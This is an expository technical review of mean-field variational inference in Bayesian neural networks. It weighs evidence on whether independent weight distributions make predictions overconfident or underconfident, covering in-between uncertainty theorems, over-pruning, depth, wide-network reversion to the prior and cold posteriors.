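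To connect this to predictive entropy, treat $f$ as the logit of a classifier with two classes, so that the first class has probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Averaging this probability over a Gaussian logit with mean $\bar f$ and variance $v$ has no closed form, but an approximation due to MacKay is

$$\bar p \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\bar f \big/ \sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}\right)}$$

A larger logit variance pulls the averaged probability towards one half. Suppose the mean logit is 3 at the familiar input $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and an unfamiliar input differs from it by the perpendicular shift $\sqrt{10}\cdot(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The mean logit is still 3, because the data don't constrain the difference of the weights, so its mean stays at the prior mean of zero. The logit variance rises to $0.1 + 10 \times 1.9 = 19.1$ under the exact posterior, but only to $11 \times 0.19 = 2.09$ under the mean-field approximation.

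| Input | Weights | Logit variance | Confidence | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Familiar | Mean-field | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar | Exact posterior | 19.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Unfamiliar | Mean-field | 2.09 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The maximum entropy for two classes is 0.69 nats. On the familiar input, the two posteriors give nearly identical predictions, so a calibration check on in-distribution data would not reveal the mean-field classifier's overconfidence. On the unfamiliar input, the mean-field classifier is still 90 percent confident. Its confidence falls as the input moves further away, but too slowly. Its logit variance reaches 19.1 after a shift of about 10, while the exact posterior reaches the same variance after a shift of 3.2.

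One could object that the example uses the worst direction. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove for linear regression that the mean-field predictive variance is too low on average when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. In the two-weight example with standard Gaussian inputs, the average predictive variance is 2.0 for the exact posterior and 0.38 for mean-field. Their analysis therefore supports this part of the traditional account, despite the paper's title.

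### What a single hidden layer cannot represent

The output of a neural network isn't linear in its weights, so narrow weight distributions need not produce narrow predictions as directly as they do in a linear model. Foong and colleagues therefore study the predictive variance directly. They focus on in-between uncertainty, meaning higher predictive variance in a gap between separated groups of training inputs.

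Their first theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ (here points, not distributions) and a third input $r$ on the straight line between them. The theorem applies in either of two situations:

- The line from $p$ to $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$.
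- The line crosses a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

In both situations, the predictive variance $\mathbb{V}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \leq \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)]$$

With a single input variable and training data at $-1$ and $1$, the bound covers the whole gap. If the predictive variance is 0.01 at both ends, it can be at most 0.02 anywhere between them. With data at $-1$ and $3$, the bound covers only the stretch from $-1$ to $1$, and with data at $1$ and $3$ it doesn't apply. The origin matters because the incoming weights multiply the input, so they contribute least to the variance there. Researchers usually shift their data to mean zero, which puts the origin in the middle of it.

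The theorem holds for any training objective, prior or optimiser. If the network is confident at $p$ and $q$, no setting of the means and variances makes it much less confident at $r$.

A second theorem concerns MC dropout in the same architecture. If dropout doesn't apply to the inputs, the predictive variance is a convex function of the input, so its value along any line segment can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If dropout also applies to the inputs, the result is weaker and bounds the variance only at the origin, where it is at most the largest variance among any set of points surrounding the origin.

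Both proofs turn on what independence does to the output weights. Fix the first layer for a moment, and let $h_i(x) = \max(0, a_i(x))$ be the output of hidden unit $i$, where $a_i$ is linear in the input apart from a constant. The network's output is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i h_i(x) + b$, and its variance with arbitrary output weights, if the bias $b$ is independent of them, would be

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\, h_i(x)\, h_j(x) + \mathbb{V}[b]$$

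Independence removes the middle sum, the only one that can be negative, and leaves a sum of terms $h_i(x)^2$ with non-negative factors. Each term is flat at zero on one side and curves upwards like a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and so is the sum. A convex function can't rise and then fall along a line.

Three hidden units show why the negative terms matter. Let the input be a single number, and let the units compute $\max(0, x+1)$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$. Suppose the three output weights vary together as $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. The output is then $z$ times a tent that rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Now give the weights the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but make them independent:

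| Input $x$ | Variance, weights varying together | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

With training data at $-1$ and $1$, the first version fits both points exactly and is uncertain between them. The independent version is very uncertain at $x = 1$. Reducing its variance there requires shrinking the first weight's variance, which is also the only source of variance at $x = 0$. In this small network, the variance at $x = 0$ is at most a quarter of the variance at $x = 1$.

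According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), the general reason is that any change in one weight that moves the function in the gap also moves it at the data unless other weights change to compensate, which independent weights can't do.

For MC dropout with undropped inputs, the convexity argument is enough to prove the bound, because the first layer is fixed. In a mean-field network the first layer is also random, which adds a second variance term. Because the first layer's weights are independent, this term is a sum over hidden units of the variance of each unit's output times the squared mean of its output weight. These unit variances aren't convex, but along the lines that the theorem covers, each one grows with distance from the origin on one side and is at least as large there as at the same distance on the other side. Each unit's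 variance at $r$ is therefore no larger than its variance at the end of the line on the side where it grows. That end is $p$ for some units and $q$ for others, so the bound adds the variances at both ends.

Foong and colleagues also checked numerically that the limit applies in practice. They trained one-hidden-layer networks of 50 units to match the variance of a target with high variance in the gap, doing so directly, without using the ELBO. The fitted mean-field variance was too low near the origin and too high away from it. The MC dropout variance was almost constant.

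### Whether the exact posterior does any better

A limit on the approximation matters only if the exact posterior doesn't share it. This needs checking, because exact inference in Bayesian linear regression also gives a convex predictive variance, and nobody considers that a defect of the inference.

Foong and colleagues used HMC and a Gaussian process as references for the exact posterior. They used 250,000 HMC samples for the one-hidden-layer network. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution in regression problems. As the hidden layers of a Bayesian network become wider, its prior and posterior over functions converge to those of a particular Gaussian process, as long as the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer.

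The training data were two clusters of points in the plane, around $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the network had 50 hidden units. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable predictions, which is good evidence that both were close to the exact posterior, since the methods have little in common. Their predictive variance was much larger near the origin than at the clusters, but the mean-field network and MC dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

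All the methods used the same prior and data, so the experiment isolates the effect of the approximation better than any comparison of entropy histograms could. But its scope is narrower than that of the theorems, because Foong and colleagues chose priors that give outputs of a moderate size. They did not study the common practice of giving every weight a prior variance of 1, which in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units produces outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training. They acknowledge that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might together produce useful uncertainty, but such uncertainty would bear little relation to the exact Bayesian answer.

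### More layers help in principle

Networks for images almost always have more than one hidden layer, and in principle the added depth removes the limit. The third theorem of Foong and colleagues shows that mean-field ReLU networks with two hidden layers can simultaneously approximate any continuous predictive mean and any continuous, non-negative predictive variance as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The same is true of MC dropout, again if the inputs aren't dropped.

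In the construction for mean-field networks, nearly all the weights have variances so small that they are practically fixed. Two units in the second hidden layer matter. One reproduces the desired mean, up to a constant. The other reproduces $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds a variance of $h(x)$ to the output.

All the uncertainty in this network comes from one weight. Every sampled function equals the mean plus a random multiple of the same curve $\sqrt{h(x)}$, so the functions spread apart in the gap, but their deviations from the mean all have the same shape. The theorem guarantees the right mean and variance at each input separately, but not the right covariances between outputs at different inputs. It also doesn't guarantee that maximising the ELBO will find such a network.

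Foong and colleagues tested that last point with what they call the overconfidence ratio:

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb{V}_{q}[f(x)]}}$$

The numerator is the predictive variance of the limiting Gaussian process, and the denominator is that of the approximation. When $\gamma$ is 1, the error bars are the right length, and when it is 10, they are ten times too short. The ratio was computed at 300 points along the line through the two clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers. Between the clusters, mean-field networks and MC dropout were often overconfident by an order of magnitude, and at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Adding layers did not help. HMC could be run reliably only with one or two hidden layers, where it stayed close to the Gaussian process.

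When the experiment was repeated with smaller prior variances, both methods tended to be less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in the deeper networks. On random pairs of clusters in five dimensions, three-layer networks either had too little uncertainty between the clusters or had just as much at the data.

The optimiser might simply have failed to find a good solution. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained two-hidden-layer networks to match the mean and variance of a reference posterior with plenty of in-between uncertainty, which is possible by the third theorem. They then replaced this objective with the ELBO in steps of a tenth and continued training on the ELBO alone for 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared. Because the optimiser started from a good solution and moved away from it, the ELBO was evidently higher for other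 solutions, at least in these small networks.

That finding shifts a little of the blame from independence to the training objective, the ELBO. Independent weights can't represent in-between uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer. They can in a network with two, but only through weight distributions that don't score well on the ELBO. A defender of the view can reply that these distributions score worse because they are far from the prior or match the posterior over weights poorly, and that a family with correlations would include better ones. The experiment is compatible with that reply but doesn't establish it.

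### Consequences on real data

The practical cost is clearest when an algorithm uses the predictive variance to make decisions. In active learning, a model repeatedly asks for the label of the input about which it is most uncertain. Foong and colleagues ran this on Naval, a regression dataset with 14 input variables and 11,934 points. Each model started with five labelled points and chose 50 more. The table gives the average error on held-out data, on a scale where always predicting the mean would score about 1:

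| Model and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
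| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, a mean-field network learned almost nothing when it selected its own training points by variance, but did well when they were selected at random. The inputs in the Naval dataset form clusters at different distances from the origin. The network never selected points from the clusters nearest the origin, where it was most confident despite having no labels, and kept selecting them from distant clusters that it had already sampled heavily. The first theorem would lead one to expect this pattern, although few of the points involved can satisfy its exact conditions. With four layers, selecting by variance did about as well as selecting at random.

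Ordinary benchmarks miss this failure. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* compares two ways of splitting standard regression datasets. A random split puts test points among the training points, and mean-field networks were among the best methods under this split. The other split sorts the data by one input variable, tests on the middle third and trains on the rest. Under this split, mean-field networks failed on two of the datasets, Naval and Energy, about as badly as ordinary networks with a single setting of the weights. Another approximation, the linearised Laplace method, avoided these failures.

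### Over-pruning

Besides narrowing the Gaussians, variational inference can switch off hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined a mean-field network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained on a small dataset of Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the output weight had a narrow distribution around zero and all the incoming weights had exactly their prior distributions, so only the other 11 units still affected the predictions.

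The cause is the ELBO's penalty for moving weights away from the prior. Once a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer influence the fit, so they can return to the prior and avoid the penalty. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the divergence between a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ and a standard Gaussian prior, which is $\frac{1}{2}(s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. If an active unit needed a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of its 13 incoming weights, one per input variable in the Boston data, those weights would add 23.5 nats to the penalty, and more if their means were away from zero. Switching the unit off with an output weight of standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats. Switching it off therefore raises the ELBO if the unit improves the fit by less than the difference.

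The output weight's posterior has to be tightly concentrated around zero. If it returned to the prior like the other weights, the unit would add random noise to every prediction and worsen the fit to the training data.

The formula for $\mathbb{V}[f(x)]$ shows that an output weight fixed at zero contributes nothing to the predictive variance at any input, even far from the data. The weights into its hidden unit keep their full prior variance, so a summary of the weight distributions could make the network look very uncertain, but none of that uncertainty reaches the output. Under the exact posterior, a handful of data points would leave most output weights uncertain, and the hidden units' contributions could still cancel at the training data but not elsewhere.

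Trippe and Turner designed an experiment to rule out two explanations for pruning, that optimisation had gone wrong and that the model didn't suit the data. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used the network to generate datasets of 5, 25 and 100 points, and started the mean-field approximation at those weights with small variances. Many units still switched off as the variances grew during training. The resulting functions had a few steps, one for each remaining unit. Pruning was less severe with more data.

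Over-pruning supports the independence view less strongly than the theorems do. Trippe and Turner measured the quality of fit on ordinary test data and did not examine OOD inputs, so the link from pruned units to overconfidence on such inputs is an inference. Pruning also hurts the fit, which is a different problem from overconfidence. Independence may not be the main cause of pruning, either. A version in which all weights had the same fixed variance, and which therefore couldn't prune, often predicted better than the ordinary mean-field network. A version with correlations within each layer mostly predicted worse, though Trippe and Turner note that it lacked a training technique the other two used. They attribute pruning to learned variances combined with the KL term. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) likewise traces over-pruning to the tension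 between the likelihood and the KL term, and notes that it gets worse as networks become more overparameterized.

### From low-dimensional regression to images

Most of this evidence comes from regression problems with 1 to 14 input variables. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs and a softmax output, and some of the arguments apply to them better than others.

The softmax is a minor obstacle, because class probabilities depend on differences between logits and the general version of the first theorem covers these differences as well as single outputs. It applies because the difference of two output weights from one hidden unit is still independent of the weights from other units. But low variance doesn't imply low entropy, since every sampled network can give the classes nearly equal logits. The theorems limit how much the sampled networks' logits can differ, and so how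 far averaging can reduce confidence when the mean logits favour one class.

The geometric conditions are a much bigger obstacle. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so the origin never lies between two images. Once the mean image is subtracted, the first condition requires $q$ to be something like a photographic negative of $p$. The second condition requires two images that differ in a single pixel. Foong and colleagues extend the bound from lines to boxes around the origin by adding up the variances at all the corners, but a box in the space of MNIST images has $2^{784}$ corners, so the sum is too large to restrict the variance inside the box. The convexity result for MC dropout has no such conditions, but it only limits the variance at mixtures of images on which the network is confident, and a letter is unlikely to be a mixture of digits.

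An OOD image thus usually lies off to the side of the training images, as in the two-weight example, rather than between them in the sense of the theorems, so the argument from narrow weight distributions applies. That argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it requires the uninformed directions to be slanted, with the data fixing some combination of weights and leaving others free. Some MNIST pixels near the border are black in every training digit. The weights attached to these pixels have no effect on the training fit, so they keep their prior distribution in both the exact posterior and the mean-field approximation. If a letter has ink there, the mean-field network has all the variance it should have from those weights, unless over-pruning has switched off the units involved.

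Over-pruning could be stronger in image networks, where a hidden unit may have 784 incoming weights to return to the prior instead of 13. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the likelihood term grows with the data, which could weaken over-pruning. Trippe and Turner suspect that over-pruning explains why researchers can delete so many weights from mean-field image networks with little loss of accuracy.

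The comparison with the exact posterior is the hardest part to transfer to image classifiers. In the two-cluster experiment, HMC and the Gaussian process both indicated that the exact posterior was uncertain in the gap, and only because of this could the overconfidence be attributed to the approximation. Foong and colleagues offer no such reference for image classifiers, and they describe their results as most relevant to regression with few input variables. If the exact posterior of an image network were also confident about letters, a perfect approximation to it would fail the entropy test too.

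## The view that mean-field networks are adequate or underconfident

The case against independent weights rests mostly on small networks with few input variables, and some researchers doubt that it applies to the deep networks used in practice. They argue that a deep network can produce a given set of predictions in so many ways that assuming independence does little harm. Other researchers have found mean-field predictions too uncertain. In one analysis this happens on every input once the layers are wide enough, and in another it happens on inputs that resemble the training data. Underconfidence is also a defect, so these researchers aren't defending mean-field networks, but their results contradict the idea that such networks are always overconfident.

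### Depth instead of correlated weights

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, judge an approximation by its predictions, as Foong and colleagues do. A shallow network may need correlated weights to produce a rich distribution of predictions, but a deeper network might produce the same distribution from independent weights.

The argument is easiest to follow in a linear network, which has no activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, which is equivalent to multiplying it by the product of those matrices. Even if all the weights are independent, the entries of the product matrix usually aren't, because they depend on some of the same weights.

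Take a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, $f = v\,(u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2)$. The entries of its product matrix are $vu_1$ and $vu_2$. Let the three weights be independent. Give $v$ a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.9, and give $u_1$ and $u_2$ means of 1 and $-1$ and variances of $1/9$. Then

$$\mathbb{V}[vu_1] = \mathbb{V}[vu_2] = 0.9\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(vu_1, vu_2) = 0.9 \times 1 \times (-1) = -0.9$$

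These are the variances and covariance of the exact posterior in the two-weight example. No pair of independent weights could reproduce them. The predictive variance is again 0.1 along the data and 1.9 across them. A second hidden unit with nearly fixed weights can supply any mean the data require. The entries are no longer Gaussian, but the predictive variance is correct in every direction.

With two weight matrices, entries of the product that differ in both row and column share no factor, so their covariance is zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three matrices, every pair of entries can have a non-zero covariance. They also show that a product of three matrices can reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a correlated family that several Bayesian networks use. In that construction, the two outer matrices are fixed and the middle one has independent Gaussian entries.

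Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a product of three matrices can't reproduce every possible covariance. For a layer of 100 by 100 weights, three mean-field matrices have 60,000 parameters, while a full-covariance Gaussian has about 50 million.

A network with ReLU-like activations has a separate product matrix for each region of input space where the network is linear. Farquhar and colleagues extend the covariance result to these local matrices for activations that are never exactly zero over a whole range. This excludes the ReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, but they expect the result to hold for ReLU networks in practice. But the extension only describes predictions close to one input, and a digit and a letter are unlikely to lie in the same region.

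Foong and colleagues had shown that two hidden layers are enough for a mean-field network to match any continuous predictive mean and variance. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions and with a wide enough second layer, such a network can match the whole probability density of a regression output at each input. They note that a close match may require very wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which can lower the ELBO. The theorem therefore doesn't show that variational inference will find such a network.

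### Tests of the depth argument

If deep networks have posteriors with little correlation between weights, a mean-field approximation loses little even in weight space. Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to look for such posteriors on the two-moons task, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Their networks had one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. They fitted two Gaussians around one peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without, and measured how much worse the second fit was. The difference was large for one hidden layer and shrank rapidly with depth.

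This is direct evidence about the posterior, but it has weaknesses. Every HMC chain started from a mean-field solution, which may have steered it towards peaks that suit the approximation. Each run collected 1,000 samples, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix, since the matrix for 1,000 weights has about 500,000 distinct entries. For the ReLU networks, accuracy fell from 99 percent with one hidden layer to 75 percent with ten, so the samples from the deepest networks are less reliable.

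Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, repeated the check with published HMC samples from much larger networks. In a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, most layers had nearly uncorrelated weights. The evidence from the posterior is mixed for image networks. In a ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier, the early layers also had nearly uncorrelated weights, but the middle and later layers showed more correlation. Farquhar suggests that the extra correlation could be an estimation error, since there were only 150 samples per chain on CIFAR-100.

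The other tests compare performance. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, correlated weights gave better predictions with one hidden layer but not with more. On CIFAR-100, Farquhar and colleagues found no difference in likelihood or accuracy between two versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. They also collected published results for ImageNet:

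| Network | Method | Weight distribution | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Correlated | 66.4% | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Independent | 78.6% | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Correlated | 78.6% | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Independent | 80.0% | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Correlated | 79.1% | 0.028 |

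VOGN, a variational method for mean-field networks, does better here than the correlated alternative. Farquhar and colleagues describe the independent version of SWAG as marginally worse calibrated, which understates the difference, because its error is at least twice as large in both networks. All these comparisons use in-distribution data, so they don't directly test performance on OOD images.

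### The reply to the theorems on in-between uncertainty

Farquhar and colleagues accept the theorems of Foong and colleagues but object to applying them to large classifiers. The main theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. It also bounds the variance of the logits, not of the classifier's decisions. The largest experiment had only 55 training points.

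They also show that deeper networks can have in-between uncertainty. A mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on two clusters of 750 points, was clearly more uncertain in the gap than a network with one hidden layer, though less uncertain than HMC. For the deeper network, they tried a range of temperatures, which set the balance between prior and data, and used 65. The ordinary ELBO has a temperature of 1, so the result shows that the network can represent in-between uncertainty, but not that standard training produces it.

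The reply doesn't address the experiment in which a mean-field network started with plenty of in-between uncertainty and lost it during training on the ELBO. A proof that good mean-field distributions exist can't explain that loss, and Farquhar later conceded that the work doesn't show that variational inference finds those distributions. The depth argument therefore establishes that independence between weights doesn't force a deep network to be overconfident on OOD images. Whether trained networks are overconfident depends on where the ELBO is highest.

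### Very wide networks revert to the prior

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove a result about exactly that. For some networks, the ELBO is highest at a mean-field distribution whose predictions barely depend on the data, provided that the layers are wide enough. The proof assumes the following:

- The network is fully connected, with any number of hidden layers, each $J$ units wide.
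- The activation function is odd, meaning $\phi(-t) = -\phi(t)$, and its slope is bounded. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, and a more general version of the theorem covers the sigmoid.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with constant noise, as in ordinary regression.
- Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and the network divides the sum entering each later layer by $\sqrt{J}$. This keeps the prior variance of the output finite as $J$ grows.

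For a fixed dataset, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field approximation then converges to that of the prior as $J$ tends to infinity. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

The cause is the ELBO's penalty for moving weights away from the prior. Consider a linear network with one input, $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{J}}\sum_k v_k u_k x$, and suppose the data call for a mean output of 1 at $x = 1$. Write $\bar v_k$ and $\bar u_k$ for the means of the weights. Because the weights are independent, the products $\bar v_k \bar u_k$ must add up to $\sqrt{J}$. A weight with mean $\mu$ adds at least $\mu^2/2$ to the KL term, so

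$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\bar v_k^2 + \bar u_k^2\right) \;\geq\; \sum_k \bar v_k \bar u_k \;=\; \sqrt{J}$$

That is 10 nats for 100 hidden units, 100 nats for 10,000 and 1,000 nats for a million. The possible improvement in fit doesn't grow with the width, so beyond some width the ELBO is higher if the network doesn't fit the data at all.

The exact posterior avoids this penalty through correlations. In each sampled network, the output weights can adapt to that sample's hidden units, so the incoming weights can stay close to the prior. Independent output weights can't adapt, so the means of the incoming weights have to move as well. The earlier workshop paper, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, makes a similar comparison with random features models, whose incoming weights are drawn once and then fixed. Such a model can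 still fit the data, and adding units incurs no penalty for the incoming weights.

The theorem depends on the activation being odd. If the incoming weights have mean zero, the average output of an odd unit is zero, so the mean prediction can vary with the input only if the means of the weights on both sides of the unit shift. The average output of a ReLU unit is positive and varies with the input. Shifting the mean of every output weight by $1/\sqrt{J}$ then makes the mean prediction vary with the input, for a total penalty of half a nat at any width $J$. Coker and colleagues use this to construct datasets on which wide ReLU networks don't revert to the prior. In their experiments, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit the data worse, but it was unclear whether they were approaching the prior.

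Coker and colleagues also admit that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. The bounds guarantee reversion only if the width $J$ grows faster than $N^{L+1}$, where $N$ is the number of training points and $L$ the number of hidden layers. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and one hidden layer, $N^{L+1}$ is 3.6 billion. Reversion happened at much smaller widths on a toy dataset with two points at $-1$ and $1$, where the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean above a width of 1,000. The variance may converge more slowly. In the workshop paper, which used datasets of at most 27 points, the variance was still far from the prior variance at widths up to 32,000.

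For a logistic likelihood, Coker and colleagues prove only that the means and variances of the network's outputs approach their prior values. They conjecture that the whole distribution approaches the prior. If this also holds for a ten-class classifier, the averaged prediction would be uniform, because the prior treats all classes alike. Its entropy would be 2.30 nats for both digits and letters, much like that of an untrained network. The mean-field networks of Blundell and colleagues are clearly far from this limit, since they classify MNIST accurately with 1,200 units per layer.

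The theorem also weakens the depth argument, because it holds for any number of hidden layers. Good mean-field distributions exist for a deep, wide network, but under the theorem's assumptions the ELBO is higher near the prior.

### Too much variance where the data lie

Odgers and colleagues find both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same model. They study linear regression with $P$ weights, where the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation both have explicit formulas. Their analysis uses the eigenvectors of the exact posterior's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular directions in which the weights vary independently. If every weight has the same Gaussian prior, these are also the principal directions of the training inputs. The more the inputs vary along a direction, the smaller the posterior variance $\delta_q$ in that direction.

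One of their lemmas rewrites the mean-field variance of weight $i$ as a weighted harmonic mean of the variances $\delta_q$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \sum_{q=1}^{P} \frac{w_{iq}}{\delta_q}, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{P} w_{iq} = 1$$

The factor $w_{iq}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight $i$ and eigenvector $q$. The true variance of weight $i$ is the arithmetic mean of the posterior variances along the eigenvectors, weighted by the same factors. In the two-weight example, these variances are 0.1 and 1.9 and each factor is one half, so the arithmetic mean is 1 and the harmonic mean is 0.19, as found earlier.

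A harmonic mean lies between the smallest of the values averaged and their arithmetic mean. Because of the upper bound, mean-field variances are too small for individual weights. In the direction where the training inputs vary most, the exact predictive variance is the smallest $\delta_q$, so by the lower bound the mean-field variance there is at least as large as the exact one.

Another lemma connects the errors in different directions. The ratio of the mean-field predictive variance to the exact one, averaged over the $P$ eigenvectors, is always 1. In the two-weight example, the ratios are $0.19/0.1 = 1.9$ along the data and $0.19/1.9 = 0.1$ across them. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this, although the proof is short. The ratios add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Sigma^{-1}S$, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of mean-field variances.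 Each variance is one over the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so each of the $P$ weights contributes 1 to the trace.

Therefore, if the mean-field variance is too small in some directions, it must be too large in at least one other. The errors can differ in size, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but can rise almost to $P$.

The main theorem, Theorem 3.7, says that the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. Let $\nu$ be the noise variance, $v_0$ the prior variance of each weight and $N$ the number of training points. For any covariance matrix $A$, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is

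$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[x^\top A x\right] = \frac{\nu}{N}\left(\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}A) - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A)}{v_0}\right)$$

The first trace is $P$ both for $A = \Sigma$ and for $A = S$. Subtracting one case from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[x^\top S x\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[x^\top \Sigma x\right] = \frac{\nu}{N v_0}\left(\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{Tr}(S)\right) \geq 0$$

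The difference of traces on the right is how much mean-field inference underestimates the variance for inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. Its overestimate of the variance on the training inputs is therefore exactly proportional to this underestimate.

The proof also shows that the excess is harmless when there are many more training points than weights, because the mean-field average over the training inputs can't exceed $\nu P/N$, which is then a small fraction of the noise. But neural networks often have more weights than training points.

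### One informative direction among many

Odgers and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all training inputs lie on the line through $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The data inform only that direction, and the posterior is as wide as the prior in the other $P-1$ directions. Each mean-field variance is the harmonic mean of the small posterior variance in the informed direction and $P-1$ copies of the prior variance, so the informed direction contributes less as $P$ grows.

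The table continues the two-weight example, with an exact variance of 0.1 along the data and 1.9 in all other directions:

| Number of weights | Mean-field variance, any direction | Ratio to exact, along the data | Ratio to exact, across the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 16 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 1.87 | 19 | 0.98 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field approximation is almost right on unfamiliar inputs but badly underconfident on familiar ones. In experiments by Odgers and colleagues, its predictions on familiar inputs were nearly indistinguishable from the prior's, and using the single most probable setting of the weights gave far better predictions.

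They state the limit as a general proposition, but their proof requires the exact variance along the data to stay fixed as $P$ grows, as it does in the table. If each input coordinate keeps its size instead, the input vectors get longer and the exact variance falls roughly as $1/P$. The mean-field variance then stays below the prior variance, but its ratio to the exact variance along the data still grows with $P$.

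### The cold posterior effect

If a posterior approximation is too wide for familiar inputs, narrowing it should improve the predictions. Researchers had already observed such an improvement in neural networks. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, named it the cold posterior effect. They introduce a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

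At $T = 1$ this is the exact posterior. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability concentrates on the most probable weights.

Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures. Accuracy and likelihood on test images were much better below $T = 0.1$ than at $T = 1$, and stayed better down to 0.0001. At $T = 1$, the Bayesian average did worse than an ordinary network. For a classifier of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

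In variational inference, the usual way to get a similar effect is to multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a factor below 1. Wenzel and colleagues list published factors from one half down to 0.00001. This version strengthens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) uses the name "cold posterior effect" for both versions, but Odgers and colleagues distinguish them and prefer to apply the temperature to both the likelihood and the prior. In their linear model, doing so multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged.

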